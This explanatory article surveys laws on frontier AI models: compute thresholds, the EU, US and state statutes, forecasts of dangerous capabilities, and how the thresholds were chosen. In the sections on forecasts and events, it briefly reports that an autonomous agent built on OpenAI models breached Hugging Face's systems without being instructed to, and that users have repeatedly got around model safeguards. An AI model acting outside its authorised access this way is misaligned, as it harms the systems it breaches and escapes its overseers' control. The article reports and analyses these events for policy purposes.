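# Laws for frontier AI models written ahead of the systems they govern

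## What frontier-model laws are

Frontier-model laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models. The European Union included such duties in a chapter of its AI Act, whose terms negotiators settled in December 2023. President Biden had issued an executive order on the subject a few weeks earlier, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted statutes. Congress is considering bills but has passed none. Unlike most technology regulation, these laws determine which models they cover mainly by the amount of computation used to train them, and they impose duties on developers before anyone has been harmed.

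### How developers train a foundation model

A current language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. These start random. During training, the developer's software runs text through the function in small pieces called tokens (words or fragments of words), and the function returns a probability for every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

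A model acquires its abilities through training, not from rules of grammar or facts of chemistry that engineers write into it. The developer discovers those abilities largely by testing the trained model. Before training, a company can therefore state fairly exactly how much computation it will use, but it can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Much of the design of these laws follows from this difference in predictability.

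Training continues after this first stage. In fine-tuning, the developer keeps adjusting the parameters using a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A foundation model is one that other people build on, so a single model may sit beneath a chatbot, a programming assistant and a customer-service tool. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chess program meets none of these conditions, however much computation is used to train it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the three conditions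 word for word. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing.

### FLOP and powers of ten

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip. The laws are based on the total number of operations.

For the main stage of training a language model a rough formula gives that total:

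training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training uses for each token. About two occur when the model makes its forecast (one multiplication, one addition), and about four more when the software works out the corrections. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 operations.

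That number has 24 digits when written out, which is one reason for the notation. Another is that the computation used to train leading models has grown by multiples, and a step from 10^25 to 10^26 is a tenfold increase. Outsiders' estimates of the computation in a company's training run can also be wrong by a factor of about two, so more precise figures would often imply accuracy the estimates don't have.

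A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of the leading AI processors of 2023, would need some 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand of these chips would need about two months at peak speed, or four to six months at the half to a third of peak that real training runs tend to reach. Only a company with access to a very large data centre can do this much computation.

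SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", presumably so that a developer cannot avoid the law by changing the number format its chips use. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

### What "frontier" means

The frontier ordinarily means the most capable models at a given moment, a set that changes every few months. The American laws instead use a fixed amount of training compute, usually 10^26 operations. California, Illinois and New York all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount. The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill, does the same, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

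A model can fit one of these meanings without fitting the other. A model that crossed the legal threshold in 2025 keeps the label after better models have overtaken it, while a very capable model may never get the label if its developer found a way to train it with less computation. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in their findings in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

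Most of these laws also place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a frontier model and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of firms meet this definition for now, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

### Duties before harm and liability after it

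Law can respond to a dangerous activity after it causes harm or before. Under liability, the injured party sues after the event and must usually show that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the loss. Under before-the-fact regulation, which lawyers call *ex ante*, a company must do certain things and breaks the law if it fails to do them, even if nothing goes wrong. Medicines are subject to both, since a regulator examines a drug before sale and patients can sue afterwards.

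Frontier-model laws belong with the first half of the medicine system, though they are much lighter than drug approval. A developer that fails to publish a required safety plan breaks the law even if its model never injures anyone. But none of the three state statutes requires an official to judge a model safe before its release. The closest is the Illinois rule that, from 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which covers matters such as ownership and contact persons.

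Older law still applies alongside the new system. The Illinois General Assembly made the Act's duties additional to those under other law, but gave private persons no right to sue over a breach of the Act itself. California has since linked the two systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the state's SB 813 and AB 1405, both of 2026, regulate the people who audit AI companies. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, but under one of them an audit can help reduce a company's liability.

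The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of when to rely on lawsuits rather than regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability deters poorly where the injurer could not pay for the whole harm or might escape suit, and works well where companies know much more about their own risks than a regulator could. A single frontier AI disaster might cost more than a young company owns, and investigators might struggle to trace an attack back to the model that assisted it, which favours regulation. But developers know far more about their models than any state agency, which favours liability. Duties to publish and report make most sense as a response to this knowledge gap, since they give the state some of the developers' knowledge. The revenue threshold fits the analysis less well, because it puts the heavier duties on the firms best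 able to pay damages. The reason given in SB 53's findings is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

### Rules on models and rules on uses

Other AI laws regulate particular uses. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, placed duties on those who develop or deploy "high-risk" systems for consequential decisions about people in employment, housing, credit, insurance and education. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), it bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff.

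Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a small statistical model that it trained in an afternoon. A law on uses applies because the score affects whether someone gets credit, but no frontier-model law applies because the training took so little computation. Now suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own engineers use it. A law on uses, like Colorado's, does not apply because the model has not affected anyone's loan or job. SB 53 already applies, and if the laboratory is a large frontier developer, its safety plan must cover the catastrophic risks of internal use. Frontier-model laws mostly do not cover buyers of AI products. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business subject to New York's developer requirements. The EU's AI Act contains both rules on uses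 and rules on frontier models, in different chapters.

The two families also rest on different evidence. Legislators writing a rule on hiring software can examine products on the market and borrow from decades of discrimination law. No such material existed for the first frontier-model texts. When Biden signed his order in October 2023, no publicly known model had reached the 10^26 operations at which its main reporting duty began. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the leading model, used about a fifth of that. The state statutes are also forward-looking. In California, a person becomes a frontier developer on starting to train a frontier model, and the computation they intend to use counts along with what they have already used, so some duties can begin before the model is finished. The findings refer to what advanced systems "could" do and to a government able to respond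 "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

This description fits the texts of 2023 and 2024 better than the later ones. Outside estimates put a few models, including xAI's Grok 3, above 10^26 operations before Newsom signed SB 53. The FRONTIER Act reached the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) links the breach to another bill from the same day.

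### Dates and status

As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state frontier statutes in force. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) follows on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Illinois Act starts to take effect on the same day, but delays its requirements for a published safety plan and audits until 2028. The National Law Review alert lists incident reporting and whistleblower protection as starting in 2028, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) agrees with the Act's text that only the safety plan and audits are delayed.

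In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment that has no bill number. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that it ran to 269 pages and that its drafters wrote that it "isn't a final product". The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft and went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the congressional term ends.

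| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Key dates | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model chapter | European Union | Act in force 1 August 2024; chapter applies from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | United States (president) | Biden's signature 30 October 2023; Trump's revocation 20 January 2025 | Revoked |
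| SB 1047 | California | Introduction February 2024; Newsom's veto 29 September 2024 | Dead |
| SB 53 | California | Signature 29 September 2025; effect from 1 January 2026 | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York | First signature December 2025; signature of the final version 27 March 2026; effect from 1 January 2027 | Enacted, about to take effect |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Final passage 29 May 2026; signature 6 July 2026; effect from 1 January 2027, some provisions from 1 January 2028 | Enacted, about to take effect |
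| SB 813 and AB 1405 | California | Signature 9 September 2026; executive order of 18 September brings some deadlines forward by about a year; auditor registration set for 1 January 2029 | Enacted, registration not yet compulsory |
| Great American AI Act | United States (House) | Release 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | United States (House) | Introduction 23 July 2026; Trahan's outline of a revision 19 November 2026 | In committee, revision under way |

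### Expectations in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar examination, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, OpenAI's leaders wrote that AI systems might conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the shortest timetable, telling a Senate subcommittee in July that in two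 to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He was extrapolating from the models of that summer, which he said could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably.

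## The case for legislating before the systems exist

A forecast like Amodei's does not by itself justify a statute. Legislators might accept it and still wait, on the view that they can act once dangerous models appear or that the courts can deal with the damage. Supporters of the early bills therefore also made claims about the speed of lawmaking, the kind of harm at stake and the price of a mistaken law. Put in order, their argument has four premises:

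1. Within a few years developers are likely to build models that can materially help people carry out mass-casualty attacks, or that act beyond their developer's control.
2. Writing a law and building an agency to enforce it take about as long.
3. The harm could be irreversible, so suing the developer afterwards is not enough.
4. A duty that applies only at the frontier costs little if the forecast proves wrong.

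Supporters concluded that legislators should write the law before the dangerous models exist. No single supporter made the argument in quite this form. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) came closest, and its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The rest of the argument comes mostly from letters about SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024.

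### Dangerous models within a few years

Anderljung and colleagues based their argument on how poorly anyone can predict a model's abilities, and gave no date for when dangerous ones would appear. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add computation, parameters and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly (researchers dispute how suddenly). Users also keep finding abilities after release. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step improved its answers. The group wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities that threatened public safety on a large scale, but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation could. Because this argument depends more on uncertainty than on timing, a few years without incident would not refute it.

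A year later supporters were more definite. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders together (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom two weeks later to say that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Around 120 current and former employees of leading laboratories signed a statement in September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), and in October the company published Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*. These are the time spans they gave, with Amodei's Senate testimony for comparison:

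| Date | Who | Time span | Period implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei, to the Senate | two to three years | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| 7 August 2024 | Bengio and colleagues | "within years, rather than decades" | none stated |
| 21 August 2024 | Anthropic, letter to Newsom | "as little as 1-3 years" | August 2025 to August 2027 |
| 9 September 2024 | Laboratory employees, in Axios | "may soon" | none stated |
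| October 2024 | Anthropic, policy post | governments should act in "the next eighteen months" | by April 2026 |

Only Anthropic and its chief executive gave a number. The *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) said only that companies racing towards human-level AI may create systems that pose a risk of critical harms. Anthropic had the best access to unreleased models, but it also sold models and stood to gain if the public thought them powerful.

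In its October post, Anthropic supported its forecast with test scores. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best result rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic also cited the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, which had found that several models answered biology and chemistry questions about as well as people with doctorates. But Anthropic conceded that the help a frontier model gave a would-be attacker, beyond existing software and internet tools, was "still relatively small". The forecast therefore depended on a link between answering questions and carrying out attacks that nobody had yet measured well.

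### The forecasts against events

Developers' reports since then fit the stated periods quite well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and chemistry on its own scale, as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged the model still short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at "Critical", its top level, for the first time. That designation concerns cybersecurity,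 so it does not show that biological risk had grown since 2025.

In each case the company wrote the scale, ran most of the tests and decided the result. A high rating burdens the company, which must then add safeguards, but it also advertises the product. Bengio and colleagues had predicted that striking out SB 1047's basic measures would look like an even greater mistake "within a year", and the two designations of 2025 came within that year. But both companies tightened their safeguards under voluntary policies, with no frontier statute in force in California, so an opponent could cite the same events as evidence that the law was unnecessary.

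Outsiders have confirmed less, and their findings differ by type of harm. The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in 2026. It assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or the internet alone for tasks representing the main steps of reconstructing a virus. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people in either group finished that the trial could not exclude a moderate benefit. The trial is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models had put biological weapons within reach of untrained people, but it did not test later models or trained teams.

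The outside evidence is stronger on loss of control. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in to its systems before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, and the evaluation organisation METR then examined what the agents had done. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. This was a loss of control, though far from a mass-casualty event.

By mid-2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here", citing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", although the period covered by his Senate forecast about biology, made three years earlier, was nearly over. A forecast that something might happen is hard to prove wrong, but by his own account the cyber danger came first and the biological one was behind his forecast.

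### How long a law takes

Under the second premise, if dangerous models arrive at date C and a law takes L months to go from first proposal to binding duty, legislators must start at least L months before C. L depends on when the count begins, and both the AI Act and SB 53 had false starts.

| Law and starting point | Start | Duty applies | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from the Commission's proposal | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
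| AI Act, from the deal on general-purpose models | December 2023 | August 2025 | 20 |
| SB 53, from the introduction of SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| SB 53, from its own introduction | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |

In Europe the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models came a further year later, so 63 months passed between the proposal and an enforceable duty. That count somewhat overstates the legislators' delay, because the 2021 draft had no chapter on such models. The shorter Californian count understates the time taken, because SB 53 reused parts of the vetoed SB 1047, which TIME dates to February 2024. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom convened, which reported in June 2025. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the duties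 took their final shape in amendments of 5 September 2025, less than four months before they applied.

To have a law ready within the period in Anthropic's letter, August 2025 to August 2027, legislators working at California's pace of 23 months had to start between September 2023 and September 2025. California's started in February 2024. At the EU's pace of 51 months, they had to start between May 2021 and May 2023, and the earlier date is 18 months before the release of ChatGPT. The premise therefore holds roughly for California and more strongly for Europe. It also holds for Congress. Anthropic told Newsom that it feared Congress would not act in the necessary window, and so far Congress has not.

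Once one state has written a law, others can move faster. IAPP reports that New York legislators introduced an amendment in January 2026 that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, and that it became law in March. This slightly weakens the case for legislating early, because a legislature with a template ready can wait longer before adopting it, though someone still has to write the template early.

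The premise also combines two tasks, writing rules and building the capacity to enforce them, and the second takes longer. SB 53 came into force quickly partly because it requires documents from developers and creates no new regulator. SB 1047 at first included a Frontier Model Division, but legislators removed it before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice wanted eight new posts to handle even a July 2025 draft of SB 53, and could not do the work without extra money. California has also set the registration of AI auditors for as late as January 2029. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had already noted that nobody had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and recommended investing in standards and government expertise. If testers and tests take longest to assemble, the premise supports early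 spending on them at least as much as early statutes.

In September 2026 the lead legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" among themselves, with outside verification. Their reason, given in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), was that AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". They did not offer the framework as a replacement for legislation, but these early legislators no longer expected legislation alone to keep up.

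### Harm that a court cannot undo

Once others have copied a model's weights, its developer cannot recall it the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars and running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Competitors also catch up without any leak. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind appears to have developed a model that outperformed it, and Anderljung and colleagues estimated that someone usually reproduces or improves on a new result within one to two years. Thieves can also take weights before release, so a rule that applies only once the product goes on sale may come too late.

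Safeguards inside the model help, but users have repeatedly found ways around them. The developer also cannot guard against a dangerous ability it has not discovered. Shavell's point about defendants who cannot pay for the whole loss applies here too.

Supporters of SB 1047 did not agree on how far this argument goes. Anthropic's remaining concerns included the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It liked a provision that made the quality of a developer's safety plan count when a court assessed liability for a catastrophe. On this view, much of liability's effect comes before any disaster, because a company that expects to pay for one will spend money to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, cited the bill's lack of a licensing system and of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) as signs of how little it demanded.

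If release is irreversible, the appropriate rule is a check before release. Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, but they reserved this for cases where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. SB 53 relies on published plans and incident reports. These may expose a weak plan or warn others, but the state cannot stop a release that follows the plan. The premise that release is irreversible therefore supports a stronger law than any state has passed. Amodei moved in this direction in 2026, when he called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block deployment, modelled on aviation regulation.

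Some supporters of SB 53 used a looser idea of irreversibility. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) compared AI to social media, which legislators had left unregulated for over a decade while children used it. The worry is that an industry and its users settle into habits that are hard to change by law later. This argument does not depend on a catastrophe, but it applies equally to many technologies and gives no reason to single out models above a compute threshold.

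### The price of being wrong

People who doubt the forecast can still support legislating early if the law imposes a light enough burden. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said its signatories held "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", but all of them wanted Newsom to sign it. Bengio and colleagues noted that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Bengio (2024) called its compliance requirements light. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, expected "a feasible compliance burden". The laboratory employees wrote that companies could feasibly test their strongest models for severe harms.

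Companies had already chosen to bear much of the cost. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state bills that became law are the modest ones that mirror industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. This supports the premise, but it also implies that the laws change little at companies that already had safety plans, where their main effect is to make a voluntary promise enforceable.

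Few compliance costs have been measured. The closest figures for developers are estimates for a different rule, a federal proposal under Biden's executive order that would have required companies to report on large training runs every quarter. The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours of work a year across all respondents, and it expected at most 15 respondents. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With only five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. Three trade groups told the department that its estimate was far too low.

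As a check, Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take in the first year. ChatGPT gave 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concluded that officials systematically underestimate such costs, but for this rule one of the three answers is below the official figure and another is close to it. Chatbot guesses are also weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges. The highest dollar figure he cites, $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, comes from the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm that the rule would hardly have affected.

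Even that top figure is about 0.16% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for large frontier developers. SB 53 requires more than the federal rule did, so suppose it costs each of ten companies $1 million a year. Adding the roughly $2 million a year that California's Department of Justice expected to spend on the July 2025 draft brings the total to $12 million. SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. To break even, the law would have to lower the yearly probability of a $1 billion disaster by 1.2 percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.012 points. These inputs are rough, but even if they were off by several times, a small reduction in the probability of a very large disaster would still be enough.

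The calculation still depends on the law lowering the risk, because duties that don't are not worth imposing. Paperwork is also only part of the burden. Opponents worried more about slower innovation, and supporters had doubts about writing rules early too. Anderljung and colleagues warned that acting too early could lock in rules that no longer fit the technology. Anthropic told Newsom that the central dilemma came from the technology's rapid progress, which made regulation urgent while the methods of reducing risk still resembled research problems. It proposed rules that require a safety process without dictating its content, and thought that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

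Amodei later wrote that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that a law written ahead of time would miss the most important dangers while imposing pointless requirements. Anthropic therefore backed transparency, expecting that the information companies disclosed would help legislators write better-targeted laws once the dangers became clearer. By that reasoning, most of the benefit of a publication duty comes later, and only if legislators use what they learn.

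## How the compute thresholds were chosen

Drafters in Washington and Brussels defined the future models their rules would cover by training compute, which a company knows beforehand and which had generally risen along with ability. A law could instead cover models by ability, such as any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a developer can test for that only after training, and in 2023 nobody had reliable tests.

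### The size of a training run

A developer can work out the total from its hardware plan:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, the total is about 7 × 10^25 operations, which puts the model above Europe's threshold and below America's.

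| Threshold | Where it applied first | Time for the example cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 3.5 hours |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 14.5 days |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110, all other models | 145 days |

European legislators relied on this predictability. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, developers will know in advance that a model will cross the threshold, because training requires "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The company in the example knows on the first day that its run will pass 10^25, so its notice is due by day 14, just before the model reaches the threshold.

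The count is inexact because the American texts count every operation equally, whether it uses 16-bit numbers or 8-bit numbers, which take up half the space and are less precise. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore reach the threshold in about half the time.

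Google opposed compute thresholds while the European talks were going on. In a lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), the company argued that compute tracks a model's ability only while the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and that a developer who changes any of them may get a better model from fewer operations. It added that two models trained with equal compute would differ in safety if only one was built with careful data checks and continual safety testing. Google wanted legislators to use performance tests instead, which it likened to crash tests for cars.

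Google's comparison of two equal models does not undermine the threshold, because a threshold only selects which developers must assess their models. The careless developer in Google's example is the one whose behavior a duty to test would change. The point about better algorithms is stronger, and later models gave it more weight. But Google partly conceded that its alternative also had a problem, since tests were still "very nascent" and any indicators written into the Act would soon be out of date. A test score also exists only once there is a model to test, so it cannot trigger duties that begin during training. Google, which was about to announce its largest model yet, proposed leaving the details to voluntary codes.

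### 10^26 and 10^23 in Executive Order 14110

Anderljung and colleagues had publicized the figure of 10^26 in July 2023 as an example of a simple rule, under which regulators would treat any foundation model trained with more compute than that as potentially dangerous. Biden's order followed on 30 October. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gives no reason for the number, so a link between the two is likely but unproven.

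The order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave to the Commerce Department. This duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that was to apply until the Commerce Secretary set permanent technical conditions. The order also covered computing clusters with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 of the chips in the example and, at peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

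The 10^26 threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, and the White House probably meant it to exclude existing models. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, and the text named GPT-4 as one they did not cover. When the order came out, an administration official told reporters that the government would not recall models already available to the public.

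The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, meaning strings of DNA, RNA or protein. The order does not explain this figure either. It is probably lower because such models are much smaller than language models and their training data bears directly on the design of pathogens. Epoch AI later estimated that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University had presented in mid-2023, used about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold.

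The lower, biological threshold applies only to models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which exceeds that threshold, but the model would not be covered because OpenAI trained it on ordinary text. A model trained on a large collection of web pages plus a few million protein sequences would not be covered either. California, New York and Illinois did not adopt the biological threshold.

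### How Europe arrived at 10^25

The idea of a compute threshold entered the final negotiations on the AI Act between Parliament, the member states and the Commission in the autumn of 2023. Spain, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, the member states' body, circulated a three-tier plan before the talks of 24 October. The plan reserved heavier duties for "very capable" foundation models, which would be defined by computing power, according to a statement on the website of the French AI association Hub France IA (2023). In November Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted a reply with four criteria containing firm thresholds, according to Euractiv reporting relayed in IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

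Two drafts from the last fortnight show how far the number moved:

| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| What counts | compute used for training | "cumulative" compute used for training |
| Test of market reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | removed from the article |
| Notice to the Commission | within two weeks of meeting the conditions | also within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet them |

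The November text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives the figure as "10~26". The heading of the December text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, describes it as a revision of a Commission proposal. Negotiators reached their political deal on 8 December and kept 10^25.

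Neither draft gives a reason for the tenfold cut, but the cut removed a mismatch in the November draft. That draft defined "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so GPT-4 had them. But regulators were to presume such capabilities only above 10^26, which no known model had reached. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 made the presumption cover the models that the definition described.

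Accounts of where the idea came from differ, and the available documents do not show whose proposal persuaded the negotiators. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the deal, credits the "Center for AI Governance" with the suggestion to regulate by compute, presumably meaning the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation where Anderljung worked. It also treats the July 2023 paper as the model for the European rule. But RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper from another policy group, also asked negotiators to define frontier models by a compute threshold, and the Spanish government had its own plan.

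Accounts of the number's history also differ. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. A week after the deal, the law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* that previous drafts had suggested 10^25, and did not mention 10^26. Both accounts can be right if the firm had seen the draft of 6 December but not the one from the week before.

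Estimates of the leading models at the time of the deal show how much depended on the last factor of ten:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google, announced 6 December 2023) | 5 × 10^25, Epoch AI | yes | no |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2 × 10^25, Epoch AI | yes | no |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection) | about 10^25, the company's own figure | on the line | no |
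| Models behind ChatGPT's free version and Bard | about 10^24, Hacker | no | no |
| Llama 2, largest version (Meta) | 8 × 10^23, from parameters and tokens | no | no |

The figure of 10^24 comes from a statement that the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) published the day after the deal. The Llama figure is calculated as 6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens). Inflection announced a figure of "~10²⁵ FLOPs" for Inflection-2 in November. The Act applies only above 10^25, so this approximate figure doesn't show whether the model would have been covered.

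The Commission gave an ambiguous account of its aim. On 9 December, Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that the deal would limit how ChatGPT could operate. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a Commission official told journalists at a briefing two days later that the threshold was meant to capture roughly the frontier models of the time, but would not say whether it covered GPT-4 or Gemini. The Commission also claimed that negotiators had never discussed whether it would. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* gives much the same account of the briefing.

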